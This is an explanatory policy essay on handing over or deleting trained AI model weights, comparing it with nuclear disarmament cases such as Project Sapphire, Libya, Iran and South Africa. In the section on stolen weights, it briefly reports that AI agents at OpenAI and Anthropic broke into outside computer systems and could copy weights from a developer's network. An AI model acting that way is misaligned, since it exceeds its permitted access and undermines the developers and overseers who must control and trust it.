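# Giving Up Trained AI Models by Agreement: Handover, Deletion and the Problem of Hidden Copies

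## What it would mean to give up a trained model

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output. A developer starts with random values, runs a huge quantity of text and images through the model on thousands of specialised chips, and adjusts the values slightly after each batch until the output is good. This takes months of work and a great deal of money. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a study for the American research institute RAND, warns that an attacker who obtains the weights can abuse the model almost without restraint. The developer's filters and account checks run on its own servers, so they don't protect a stolen copy. The safeguards inside the model offer little protection either, because further training can change a model's behaviour at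 minimal cost, as *Beyond the binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations, points out.

Some models may be dangerous enough that other people want their holders to give them up. The Centre, a European think tank, cites broad expert agreement that future models will very likely help users of average skill create new pathogens or automate cyberattacks. A state, company or private person holding such a model might agree to hand over the file or destroy it, but it would be difficult to know that no copy remained. Such agreements are rare for AI, and most of the relevant experience comes from weapons programmes, promises to delete personal data and legal settlements.

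### A file that fits on one drive

The size of the file depends on the number of parameters and the number of bits used to store each one. A model with one trillion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 16 trillion bits, or 2 terabytes. Rounding each parameter to 8 bits halves that to 1 terabyte, usually with little loss of quality. Either version fits on a single home backup drive.

Models of this size are publicly available. *Kimi-K2* (2025), from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has one trillion parameters and is free to download. Moonshot released *Kimi K3*, which has 2.8 trillion, in July 2026. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, noted that its files take up 1.56 terabytes on Hugging Face, the website where developers publish models. That is about 4.5 bits per parameter, because Moonshot publishes K3 in a compressed format; at 16 bits, the model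 would need 5.6 terabytes. Copying the published files over a ten-gigabit connection, which is ordinary in a data centre, would take about 21 minutes.

Running Kimi K3 takes far more equipment than storing it. According to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here*, Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the chips that do the computation. This hardware requirement is one reason some treaty drafts focus on chips and do not regulate the files.

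### Where the copies are

Nobody has to act in bad faith for a model to exist in dozens of places. A developer makes copies in the ordinary course of work:

- During training, the developer saves the weights at intervals, so that a hardware fault does not cost weeks of progress. The last few of these checkpoints are almost as capable as the finished model.
- Backups of the checkpoints and of the final model sit in other buildings or in offline storage, often because an automatic schedule put them there.
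- Inference servers, the machines that answer users, need the weights to hand. A popular model runs on many groups of servers at once, and each group holds a full set.
- Cloud partners sell access to the model from their own data centres, so some copies can lie on hardware that the developer neither owns nor maintains.
- Fine-tuned versions are copies that have gone through some further training for a special task, such as programming or medical questions.
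- Compressed versions store each number in fewer bits, or leave some numbers out, so that the model runs on cheaper equipment.

Fine-tuned and compressed versions of a model can do most of what the original can, but they are hard to search for. The standard way to find duplicates of a file is to compute its hash, a short code derived from the contents, and look for the same code elsewhere. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so this search would miss them.

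The urgent steps that Nevo and colleagues recommended to developers in 2024 included gathering all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access. They judged that most of their steps were feasible within about a year, but the industry had not yet carried them out comprehensively. Companies may have done so since, but outsiders cannot easily tell, and legislators were still asking about access in 2026. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) quotes a letter in which they asked Amazon's chief executive how many Chinese nationals on its staff have direct or indirect access to weights "or weight-adjacent assets", and how that number has changed.

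No one can list all the copies of an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights. Such a model has "no undo button", in the words of the Centre for Future Generations, because anyone can copy and redistribute it indefinitely. Even users with nothing to hide are hard to count. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track.

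A holder may also be mistaken about its own copies. An employee with the right access can take a copy home, and an intruder can steal one from abroad. Stealing uranium leaves the stock short, but copying a file leaves the original in place, and the only sign may be an unread line in an access log. A holder could therefore sign a deletion certificate, a formal statement that it has destroyed every copy, and honestly believe it even though a copy still exists.

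### Stolen weights: the public record in 2026

Very little is publicly known about the theft of weights. Nevo and colleagues counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. They also described about 38 ways of attacking a developer, about a dozen of which probably only a state could carry out. They thought that no developer could yet protect a model that interacts with the internet from the most capable states, and that the necessary defences might take about five years to build, a period that has not yet ended.

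Concern in the US Congress has grown since. In April 2026 the Republican senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to nine AI companies to ask how they detect and guard against Chinese espionage, according to an announcement from Banks's office, *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026). At the end of September Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He requested data on every known attempt by China or another hostile party to gain illegal access to their weights, and an account of their defences. Khanna argued that the theft of one advanced model could wipe out the American lead if China obtained it, and could endanger everyone if a hostile group outside any state's control did, according to *Un responsable démocrate de premier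 plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, the French version of a Reuters story by Alexandra Alper. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters.

Alper adds that only a few cases of stolen weights are known. OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many cases of distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the answers of theirs without taking the weights. The small number of known thefts is weak evidence that thefts are rare, because a skillful thief can copy weights without leaving a sign, and a company that finds a theft has commercial reasons to keep quiet. That a senior member of the China committee had to write and ask also suggests that Congress has no reliable count. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, may be a newer route to theft. The same story recalls that agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside computer systems. An agent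 with those skills inside a developer's network could also copy the weights, although Alper reports no instance of it.

### Four different acts

People speak loosely of "withdrawing", "pulling" or "giving up" a model, and the words cover acts with very different results.

The mildest way to give up a trained model is to close the service to some or all users but keep the weights. In mid-2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, according to the trade publication MeriTalk (*Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*). Once the decision is made to restore access, doing so takes perhaps an afternoon.

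A holder can also hand over a copy. Unlike someone who surrenders uranium, the holder still has the model afterward, so a handover alone creates one more copy and one more place from which somebody might steal it. An executive order of June 2026 asks American companies to voluntarily submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. The company keeps its own copy whether the testers receive the weights or can only put questions to the model.

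Deleting the holder's copies reduces what the holder has, provided the deletion covers checkpoints, backups, copies on partners' servers and modified versions of the model. But it is the hardest step for an outsider to confirm, because an inspector who has seen a thousand empty drives still can't tell whether another drive holds a copy.

Last, somebody can remove the means to retrain: the training data, the code, the written record of what worked, and the chips. Deletion without this step may delay a developer only for as long as a second training run takes. China shows how far a shortage of chips can extend that delay. According to leaked remarks in Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*, Liang Wenfeng, the head of the developer DeepSeek, told investors that he needed 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a frontier model and that Huawei could supply 16,000. He expected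 the shortage to last at least three years. Liang had some reason to blame his supplier in front of investors, but that probably does not explain all of a more than twelvefold gap.

A holder that deletes the weights but keeps a large store of the model's answers still has good material for training an imitation, a process called distillation. Nobody knows how good the imitation would be. White House officials accuse Moonshot of building K3 partly this way, from the answers of Anthropic's Fable, but Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, cautions that the share of K3's ability that came from distillation is unknown.

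A law can cover some of these acts but not others. The Frontier Act, a bill that US representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would let the government suspend the development or deployment of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Suspending deployment would switch off access and suspending development would hinder retraining, but neither would delete the model's files.

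### Consent, free and less free

The idea of removing a dangerous asset with its holder's agreement comes from nuclear security. Some states had bomb-grade material that they did not want or could not guard properly. Another government, often the United States, offered to take it away, and the host state gave it access, as Kazakhstan did in 1994. The alternatives were seizure and sabotage, which risk war and work only if the attacker knows where all the material is.

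That last point matters more for weights than for uranium. An outsider who wants every copy of a model destroyed needs a list of the servers, backup schedules, partners and former employees, which only the holder can supply. A raid captures only what is in the building. The holder's consent is therefore valuable, even though weights, unlike uranium, can't be eliminated from a country by shipping them out.

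Few holders consent entirely freely. A holder may volunteer because the asset has become a burden. Less freely, it may agree in return for payment or security guarantees, or because a request is awkward to refuse. In spring 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to its Mythos model. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* explains that the government had no specific legal power to block the expansion and that Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request, but at the risk of worse relations. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". OpenAI likewise limited public access to GPT-5.6 after talks with the administration.

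Besides requests, a company may face lawsuits, which it may settle by agreeing to delete something, or sanctions. By July 2026 the administration was reportedly considering sanctions on companies that distil American models. Transformer suggested that Moonshot might lose enough American business to change its conduct if it were put on the entity list, the US government's trade blacklist, but said the size of the effect was uncertain.

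At some point on this scale, the holder is obeying rather than agreeing. A workable test is whether the holder could have refused and lived with the consequences. The spring request to Anthropic passes this test, but the later order to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 probably does not, if "forced" is the right word. The difference matters because a holder that gives in against its will has more reason to withhold something.

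Pressure on one holder may also send its customers elsewhere. Five Democratic senators argued in an August 2026 letter to the administration that if access to American models can vanish without notice, companies and allied governments will plan around the risk, and Chinese developers stand to gain (Senator Adam Schiff's office, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). Since those developers tend to publish their weights, the customers would be moving to models that nobody can withdraw. The worry is reasonable, but it is a forecast. The House Homeland Security Committee attributed the spread of Chinese models to cost, ease of customisation and performance close to the frontier, all of which would still attract customers even if Washington became perfectly predictable.

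### Three questions for any removal

Removing an asset by agreement raises the same three questions whether the asset is a store of uranium, a set of drawings or a file of weights.

The holder's reason for agreeing shows what a recipient would have to offer or threaten next time, and it gives a first hint of how honest the holder's declaration is likely to be. A company that wants to be rid of a legal liability and a government that fears invasion may sign similar documents but behave quite differently afterwards.

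Completeness means that the holder has given up everything it had. The recipient can check that what the holder declared is gone by weighing it or watching its destruction. It is much harder to establish that the holder declared everything, and the evidence has to come from outside the declaration, such as from production records, purchase orders, interviews or a defector. A factory that makes bomb material uses ore and electricity in amounts that an inspector can compare with its output. Training a model also uses chips and electricity on a scale that leaves records, so an inspector might well establish that a model once existed. But copying the model afterwards uses almost none of either, so those records would not show whether the holder kept a copy.

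How easily a holder could regain the ability depends partly on what it has kept, including the people who did the work the first time, and, for AI, also on what models others have released. The Centre for Future Generations cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by roughly 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The gap may be shorter now. K3 came close to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Moonshot's own tests, as reported in Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*, though Transformer judged that it still lagged the American frontier. Even a company that kept its word and destroyed every copy of a leading model might be able to download something comparable within a year or two.

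A holder's motive for giving up a model can be hard to separate from its prospects of rebuilding it. A holder that expects to rebuild or replace its model before long loses little by deleting it, and may agree readily for that reason.

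## Kazakhstan and Libya: weapons material handed over by agreement

In November 1994 the US Air Force flew about 600 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium out of Kazakhstan, whose government had offered it to Washington the year before. The operation, code-named Project Sapphire, is probably the clearest example of removal by consent. In 2003 Libya agreed to give up a whole weapons programme under much heavier pressure. People still cite its leader's violent death in 2011 when one government asks another to disarm.

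Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Bomb makers want a share of around 90 per cent. Raising the share is called enrichment, and reaching that level takes a large plant of specialised machines. A country without such a plant cannot replace its highly enriched uranium.

### A forgotten stock and an odd approach

The uranium was stored at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk, in eastern Kazakhstan. Kassenova's *Project Sapphire* (2022) explains that Ulba had made fuel from it for the Soviet Alfa submarines, and that the material stayed there when the Soviet Union collapsed. The plant then had so few orders that its staff went months without pay. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Project Sapphire* (1995), Kazakh officials came across the stock in 1992 while working out what Moscow had left in the country.

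Moscow does not seem to have missed the uranium. Kassenova thinks senior Russian officials may have forgotten about it, or the few who knew of it may have changed jobs. Russia's record-keeping made either possible. *The PCAST Panel's Findings in Summary* (Clinton Library, 1995), a paper by President Clinton's science advisers, notes that Russia still had no national inventory of its nuclear materials.

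Andy Weber, then a young diplomat at the American embassy in Almaty, recalls in Statecraft's *How to Secure Weapons-Grade Uranium* that his car mechanic asked whether he would like to buy some uranium. The mechanic led him to Vitaly Mette, Ulba's director. In December 1993, after months of dinners and a hunting trip, an intermediary passed Weber a slip of paper giving the quantity as 600 kilograms and the enrichment as 90 per cent. Weber felt he was being drawn into something like a black-market deal and worked to move it into a secret channel between governments. In Kassenova's account, the Kazakh leadership had already decided to offer the uranium to a safe buyer and deliberately chose the informal approach. Both accounts may be right, since Weber could see only his own side of the dealings.

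Kazakhstan had good reasons to give up the stock. It was about to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons, which meant opening its plants to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and it had no use for submarine fuel. It also could not guard the material properly. When Weber visited the store in March 1994 with Elwood Gift, an engineer from the Oak Ridge nuclear complex in Tennessee, he found an antique-looking padlock and one guard with a pistol. The two men also saw crates labelled for shipment to Iran, according to *U.S. team assesses unsafe fuel from ex-Soviet country* in the Manassas Journal Messenger. Plant workers said the crates held no weapons-grade uranium, but nobody confirmed their contents, and the shipper disappeared once people began asking about the paperwork.

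The US government took ten months to act on the slip of paper. Officials considered strengthening security at Ulba, but Kazakhstan could not have paid for the upkeep and its political future was uncertain. Some wanted Russia to take the uranium back, but Russia was not interested. The Department of Energy objected that buying the material would create a market for it. Weber replied that if people were selling uranium, he wanted them to come to the United States first. Clinton approved the mission on 7 October 1994.

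### What Kazakhstan received

Sapphire ran under the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme. Congress had set up the programme in 1991, at the urging of senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, to help former Soviet republics secure and destroy their nuclear and chemical weapons. The National Security Archive (2014), a research group that published the declassified papers, describes Sapphire as the programme's first major operation to secure vulnerable nuclear material. The law did not expressly cover buying such material and bringing it to America, so Pentagon officials had to spend a long time consulting their lawyers.

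The United States paid the market value of the uranium, a figure it has kept secret at Kazakhstan's request. Kazakhstan wanted more, and one of its officials complained to Jeffrey Starr, who ran the project at the Pentagon, "You're giving me what I already have." The Americans therefore added $20 million in aid. The Manassas Journal Messenger lists help with export controls and with protecting other nuclear material, patrol boats for the Caspian, a programme to find work for nuclear staff, and medical supplies. Vladimir Shkolnik, who headed Kazakhstan's atomic energy agency, has put the total compensation at $30 million. Serious bargaining over the aid began only after the uranium had reached the United States, so Kazakhstan gave up its strongest leverage before it knew how much aid it would get. Starr took that as a sign of trust, and it also suggests that money was not Kazakhstan's main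 motive.

The arrangement led to others. Kassenova reports that Kazakh officials later told the Americans about further dangers, including spent fuel containing tons of plutonium. Weber later used the same approach with a Russian virus laboratory that Iran was courting. Its director agreed to break off contact with the Iranians in return for about $3 million in research money and security improvements, and American intelligence confirmed that he had done so.

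### Measuring, packing and flying

Three C-5 transport aircraft brought the team to Ust-Kamenogorsk on 9 and 10 October. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency has released its once-secret *Project Sapphire After Action Report*, which describes the work. The team had 31 people, 25 of them technicians from a contractor at Oak Ridge. They worked twelve hours a day, six days a week, from 14 October to 11 November, and repacked the contents of 1,032 containers of assorted shapes into 448 steel drums. The material weighed about 2,200 kilograms in total, because much of the uranium was in alloys, powders, contaminated graphite and production scrap.

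The technicians used a portable laboratory to weigh and analyse the material as they packed it. They handled it in a glovebox, a sealed transparent box with gloves built into its wall. Most of the containers also held beryllium, a toxic metal. Too much beryllium in one package could have helped start a chain reaction, so the team had to calculate a safe amount for each package.

Bad weather, mechanical faults and out-of-date forecasts then delayed the aircraft for several days. Trucks with a Kazakh escort took the drums to the airport over black ice, and workers cleared the runway with a jet engine mounted on a truck. One C-5 left on 20 November with half the uranium, and two more took off the next day with the rest of the cargo and the team. They flew nonstop to Delaware, and unmarked trucks drove the drums to the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge.

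### How well the recipient checked

The Americans had tested the plant's claims before committing. On the March visit, Weber and Gift chose containers at random for the staff to open. *Analysis of HEU Samples from the Ulba Metallurgical Plant* (Gift, 1995) reports an average of 89.62 per cent uranium-235, within 0.7 percentage points of the plant's own list. The samples, which held less than 15 grams of uranium in total, were good evidence of what the material was, but they could not show how much there was or whether any was missing.

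The team determined the quantity by weighing and analysing everything as it was packed, but the public figures differ slightly. DTRA gives roughly 600 kilograms of uranium-235, while Kassenova and others give 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which at 90 per cent enrichment would contain only 540 kilograms of uranium-235. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Ulba Metallurgical Plant* gives 581 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. These gaps probably come from rounding and loose wording. But Kassenova estimates that the whole stock was enough for 20 bombs, or about 30 kilograms each, so the gap between the first two figures is equivalent to two weapons.

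William Potter, a scholar of nonproliferation, wrote in Transitions in 1995 that the team removed more material than the declared inventory. This surplus is evidence of Kazakhstan's good faith, because a holder that meant to cheat would be unlikely to hand over extra. But it is also a reason to doubt the plant's records, since records that omitted a surplus could have failed to show an earlier theft. DTRA also describes a plant employee who repeatedly gave the team false information until the team's leaders had him removed from almost all contact with it.

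American checks after delivery were weaker than planned. Conway (1996), who chaired the federal board that oversees safety at nuclear weapons plants, told the Department of Energy that the department had never carried out its sampling plan. The plan called for tests on 130 of about 1,300 cans, mainly to check whether they were safe to store. By October 1995 the last of the material had left Oak Ridge for a company in Virginia, for eventual use as fuel in power stations.

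None of these gaps did much harm, because nobody at Ulba could have kept a copy of the uranium. Every kilogram that arrived in Tennessee was one that Kazakhstan no longer had, and scales could confirm the amount. Kazakhstan had no enrichment plant, so it could not have made more without building an industry that other countries would probably have noticed. It also had little reason to try. Given Kazakhstan's intentions, the main danger of a poor count was that it could hide an earlier theft by someone else.

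### Libya's bargain

Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 but secretly tried to build a bomb, buying equipment on the black market. On 19 December 2003 he announced that he would dismantle his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. The following month American aircraft took about 25 tonnes of documents and equipment to Oak Ridge, including weapon designs sold to him by the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan and parts for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. More than a thousand further centrifuge and missile parts followed in March 2004.

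People still disagree about why Gaddafi agreed. His former foreign minister, Abdel Rahman Shalgham, pointed to a message that President George W. Bush reportedly sent in 2001, telling Gaddafi to get rid of the weapons or the United States would destroy them. Gaddafi's envoys approached Western governments in March 2003, days before the invasion of Iraq. That October, during the talks, a raid on a cargo ship turned up centrifuge parts bound for Libya, which made denial pointless. But Martin Indyk, a diplomat under Clinton, wrote in 2004 that Libya had already offered to give up its weapons in secret talks in 1999, because Gaddafi wanted an end to sanctions. If Indyk is right, the threat of force may have hurried a decision that economic pressure had largely produced. Either way, Libya was much less free to refuse than Kazakhstan.

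The programme was also at an early stage. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, had a "gut feeling" that Libya was three to seven years from a weapon. Gaddafi gave up only the prospect of a weapon, and in return he got better relations with the West, relief from sanctions and, for a time, a seat on the UN Security Council. His son Saif al-Islam claimed that the Americans had also offered security guarantees.

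Libya let British and American officials into ten sites that it had kept secret, as well as dozens of laboratories and factories. It also named its suppliers, which may have been more useful than the visits because investigators could compare the suppliers' accounts of what they had delivered with Libya's account of what it had received. The nuclear part of Libya's declaration has proved fairly accurate. In September 2011, during the civil war, rebels found thousands of barrels marked as radioactive near the town of Sabha, but the IAEA said they held yellowcake, a concentrate of natural uranium, which Libya had declared years before.

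Gaddafi had cheated on chemical weapons. After his fall, the new government declared mustard agent and artillery shells that he had withheld in 2004, and international inspectors confirmed this in early 2012. The two governments' experts finished destroying the filled munitions in early 2014. The inspectors had worked in Libya for years without finding these shells, and might never have found them if the regime had survived.

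Gaddafi also became less willing to cooperate, because he felt the West had given him too little in return, and too slowly. In 2009 he temporarily held back a shipment of enriched uranium that he had promised to send abroad, hoping to get more for it. Removing material in stages gives the holder this kind of leverage until the last load has left, whereas all of Kazakhstan's uranium had left within two days.

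### The shadow of 2011

In 2011 NATO aircraft intervened in Libya's civil war, and rebels captured and killed Gaddafi. He had argued that the campaign should stop because he had disarmed, and Saif al-Islam said openly that he regretted disarming. In March 2011 North Korea's foreign ministry said the West had coaxed Libya into disarming with promises of security and then attacked it. In 2018 John Bolton, President Trump's national security adviser, proposed Libya as the model for North Korea. Kim Kye-gwan, a North Korean deputy foreign minister, rejected the comparison and threatened to reconsider a planned summit with Trump.

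A good reply to this is that North Korea had its own reasons to want nuclear weapons, including a long military confrontation with the United States. It left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003, almost a year before Libya's announcement, and tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009, while Western governments still welcomed Gaddafi. Libya's example also did not stop Iran from accepting limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, four years after Gaddafi's death, and shipping most of its low-enriched uranium to Russia.

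It is also uncertain whether a bomb programme would have saved Gaddafi. ElBaradei guessed that Libya would have had its first weapon between 2006 and 2010, but only if the black market had kept supplying parts, and Western intelligence had already penetrated Khan's network.

So the timing rules out Libya as the original cause of either country's programme. Libya's example probably still makes promises of security less believable and leads holders to demand more before they agree. A holder can point to a leader who disarmed and was dead within eight years, and the other side has no equally vivid example of a promise kept.

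### Iran's uranium in 2026

Iran is now the hardest case for removing nuclear material by agreement. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent before the United States and Israel bombed its main nuclear sites in June 2025, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026). Inspectors have been unable to verify how much survived or where it is. A new war began on 28 February 2026 and has not ended, though most of the fighting has stopped.

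Washington wants written guarantees that Iran will eliminate its stock of enriched uranium and stop enriching, but the talks have stalled over the issue, according to an Al Arabiya report cited in Republic World's *'Risk of Renewed Conflict'*. Russia has offered to take the uranium. Kazakhstan has also offered, proposing to store it at the Ulba plant, according to RFE/RL's *Project Sapphire*. Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's national security council, replied in November that not "a single atom" would leave. He said that Iran would use the material in nuclear-powered ships and submarines, according to Kommersant's *Иран уведомил Россию об отказе вывозить из страны обогащенный уран*. Ulba's uranium was also meant for submarine fuel, but Kazakhstan had no submarines, whereas Iran claims to want nuclear-powered ones.

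The position had moved little by late November. JNS's *Iran's top diplomat sets 'red lines' on uranium stockpile* summarises an interview in which the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, repeated that removal was a red line but said he believed "a formula can be found". One possible formula is to dilute the uranium inside Iran, perhaps with help from another country, and to cap future enrichment at 3.67 per cent, a level suited to power stations. Kommersant's *Иран исключил возможность вывоза из страны обогащенного урана* describes this as a proposal from Qatar and Pakistan, again citing Al Arabiya's sources. Dilution would spare Tehran the humiliation of a shipment. But Iran could undo it more easily than Kazakhstan could have, since Iran knows how to enrich uranium and could start again if it still had, or could rebuild, its centrifuges.

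Araghchi's main complaint is about assurances, and it doesn't depend on the Libyan case. He asked what use an agreement would be if the other side broke it two months later, and recalled that fighting had resumed 15 days after a ceasefire in June.

Even a signed deal would leave the problem of confirming that Iran had handed over everything. In *Veterans Of Iran Talks Say Verification Will Be 'Heavy Slog'*, former officials told Furlong that a lot would depend on how much access inspectors got after such a long gap in monitoring. Inspectors could weigh whatever Iran handed over, but the 440.9 kilograms is an estimate from before the bombing. If Iran handed over 350 kilograms, nobody could easily tell whether the rest was under rubble or in another tunnel.

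### What carries over to model weights

Payment could work for weights much as it did for uranium. Kazakhstan's official reasonably objected to receiving only what the uranium was worth, and a developer that had spent a fortune on training would probably object too. A recipient could add things that the holder needs more than the model, such as computing time or access to a safer system. But the Department of Energy's worry about creating a market is more serious for weights, because a seller can keep a copy and sell it again, which Kazakhstan could not do with its uranium.

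Assurances matter at least as much. A state that regards a powerful model as part of its defence will ask what will protect it once the model is gone, and it will have Libya and Iran in mind. A company mainly fears lawsuits and losing ground to rivals that give up nothing. These fears are milder, and a government can do more about them. It could promise not to prosecute past conduct that the company discloses, or hold competitors to the same terms.

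Practical help also carries over to AI models, although its purpose changes. A model can be moved in minutes without aircraft, but a willing holder may lack the staff and tools to find its own copies and guard them until it has erased them. Sapphire provided Ulba with equipment to protect and account for its remaining nuclear material, and a recipient of weights could likewise pay for engineers to trace backups and lock down access.

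Gift's laboratory test has a fairly close counterpart for AI models, because an expert could run the surrendered file and confirm that it is the model in question. The weighing has no counterpart. The technicians learned how much material Kazakhstan no longer had by weighing what left Ulba, but a recipient of model weights could not learn by counting drives whether the other side had kept copies.

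## South Africa and Iraq: proving that nothing was kept

The technicians at Ulba could weigh the uranium itself, but South Africa and Iraq destroyed weapons before any inspector had seen them, so the inspectors had to work out from records, remains and interviews whether anything was left. South Africa persuaded them within two years that nothing was. Iraq never did, although its claim to have no such weapons was essentially true by 2003. The United States invaded that year partly because it believed Iraq was hiding them.

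### Six bombs, dismantled in secret

South Africa completed six nuclear devices between 1979 and 1989 and made the uranium core for a seventh. Stumpf (1995), who chaired the committee that dismantled them, said in a lecture that the government had wanted to deter Soviet-backed forces in the region, including up to 50,000 Cuban soldiers in Angola. Once that threat faded in the late 1980s, the bombs were no longer needed and might become a liability, while joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered clear advantages. Outsiders have often suspected another motive, that the white government did not want to leave nuclear weapons to its successor. Whatever the motive, South Africa was much freer than Libya to refuse to give up its weapons programme.

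President F. W. de Klerk ordered the dismantling of South Africa's nuclear devices in February 1990. Technicians removed the highly enriched uranium, melted it down and returned the last of it to the state's Atomic Energy Corporation on the night of 5 September 1991. South Africa had already joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it signed an inspection agreement with the IAEA ten days after that final return. De Klerk had appointed a retired academic to audit the work, but no foreign inspector watched it.

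South Africa declared the uranium that autumn but not the bombs, which the treaty did not oblige it to disclose. In *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament* (2022), Geoff Forden of Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, points out that the metal was enough for six bombs. He writes that this apparently made the inspectors suspicious, but that their mandate was to verify amounts, not past uses.

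A visit the following year shows that inspectors can find nothing wrong at a site and still miss important evidence. After receiving information about Vastrap, an air force target range in the Kalahari Desert, the IAEA asked to see it. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes a corrugated metal building there, which the hosts said was a store and workshop. The team took samples and found no evidence of nuclear testing. Stumpf later disclosed that in 1987 South Africa had built a corrugated iron shed at the site over one of two shafts dug for an underground test. The inspectors' finding was correct, because South Africa had never carried out the test, but this was presumably the same building, and they had probably stood on top of the shaft without knowing it.

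On 17 March 1993 de Klerk ordered his officials to destroy the programme's documents, and they finished on 23 March. The next day he told parliament about the bombs and invited the IAEA to examine everything that remained. The weapons experts who then came had the government's cooperation but few documents to work from.

### Rebuilding the uranium account

Fortunately for both sides, the records of the pilot enrichment plant, which had made the uranium for the bombs, had survived. Enrichment does not create uranium-235 but divides it between a small enriched stream and a large stream of what is called depleted uranium. The quantities should therefore add up:

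uranium-235 fed in = uranium-235 in the enriched product + uranium-235 in the depleted uranium + losses

An inspector who knows the other quantities can calculate how much enriched uranium the plant should have produced and compare the result with the declared amount. If the declared amount is smaller, the difference may be hidden uranium or measurement error.

The IAEA team's first calculation, in 1992, did not balance. The most likely cause was the depleted uranium, which the plant's managers had measured carelessly because it was worth so little. Stumpf recalls more than 270 cylinders of it, whose contents nobody had mixed evenly or analysed accurately. Together they held far more uranium-235 than all the highly enriched, weapons-usable uranium did, so a 5 per cent error in measuring them would be larger than 5 per cent of the plant's entire output of weapons-usable uranium.

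The team turned to the plant's daily records. IAEA rules required South Africa to keep them for only five years, but many went back to the mid-1970s. They showed what went in and came out, the plant's settings, when each section was running and, from 1980, its electricity consumption. The plant had made no highly enriched uranium between August 1979 and July 1981 because of a technical failure. To hide production in a period like that, somebody would have had to falsify several sets of figures and keep them consistent.

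The inspectors also estimated the maximum amount of highly enriched uranium the plant could have made, using many thousands of operating records and old technical reports on chemical losses peculiar to its process. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) concludes that the declared amount was consistent with both the uranium fed in and the plant's capacity. This agreement is fairly persuasive because the two estimates have different weaknesses. Poor measurements of the cylinders make the material balance less accurate, but they have much less effect on an estimate based on how long and how well the plant ran.

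The bombs themselves were less well documented. The inspectors could follow the highly enriched uranium from the Atomic Energy Corporation to Armscor, the state arms company that built most of the devices, and back again. They also compared the numbers on surviving parts with the log books in which engineers had recorded the assembly of each device. But the dismantling records were brief handwritten lists, and there were none for the first device. No one had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into the weapons programme, because the staff regarded it as ordinary metal.

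### What remained uncertain

The IAEA concluded only that South Africa's account was "consistent with" the evidence and that its team had found "no indication" that sensitive weapon parts remained. It had reduced the gap in the pilot plant's balance but not eliminated it, and a similar gap at a second plant, which made fuel for power stations, was still unresolved. Forden adds that the IAEA had tried to reconstruct the flow of nuclear material through the whole country and found it impossible.

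Governments acted before they had a complete account. The UN General Assembly lifted its sanctions on South Africa in October 1993, but according to Forden, the last drum of uranium was not measured until 2011. He argues that governments mainly judge whether a country has made a strategic decision to disarm, and that technical evidence can at best support this judgement. That seems right for South Africa, though the judgement would have been much harder if the plant's records had contradicted the declaration.

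The account also covered only uranium, so it could not show whether an engineer had kept a copy of a bomb design at home. The team considered a weapon part destroyed if the holder could not restore it faster or more cheaply than it could redesign or rebuild it. Deleted weights meet this standard only if every copy is gone, because copying a file back is quicker than training the model again.

### Iraq destroys the evidence

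Iraq accepted inspection because it had lost a war. After an American-led coalition drove Iraqi forces out of Kuwait in 1991, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The new UN Special Commission ran the chemical, biological and missile inspections, and an IAEA group called the Action Team ran the nuclear ones.

Robert Kelley, an American weapons engineer, was a deputy leader of the Action Team and also checked South Africa's account of its bombs. Kelley (2023) writes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that Iraq's first nuclear declaration was a few paragraphs long and covered only what the IAEA already knew. Inspectors soon found tonnes of undeclared nuclear material. The Special Commission thought the work might take as little as 90 days. Iraq also expected the inspectors to leave quickly, and it planned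 to resume its banned programmes once they had gone.

In the summer of 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed much of its chemical and biological stock, along with many missiles. It wanted to hide how much it had possessed, so it invited no witnesses and kept no adequate records. It told the inspectors about the missiles and chemical weapons in 1992, but did not admit making biological weapons until 1995.

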